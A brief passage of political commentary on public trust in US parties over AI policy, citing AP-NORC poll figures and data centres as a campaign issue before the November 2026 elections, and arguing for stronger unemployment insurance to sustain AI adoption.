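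Neither major American party clearly represents opponents of AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Data centres had nevertheless become an important issue in several major races before the November 2026 elections. A government that wanted fast adoption to last would have good reason to improve unemployment insurance first, while most voters still have jobs.
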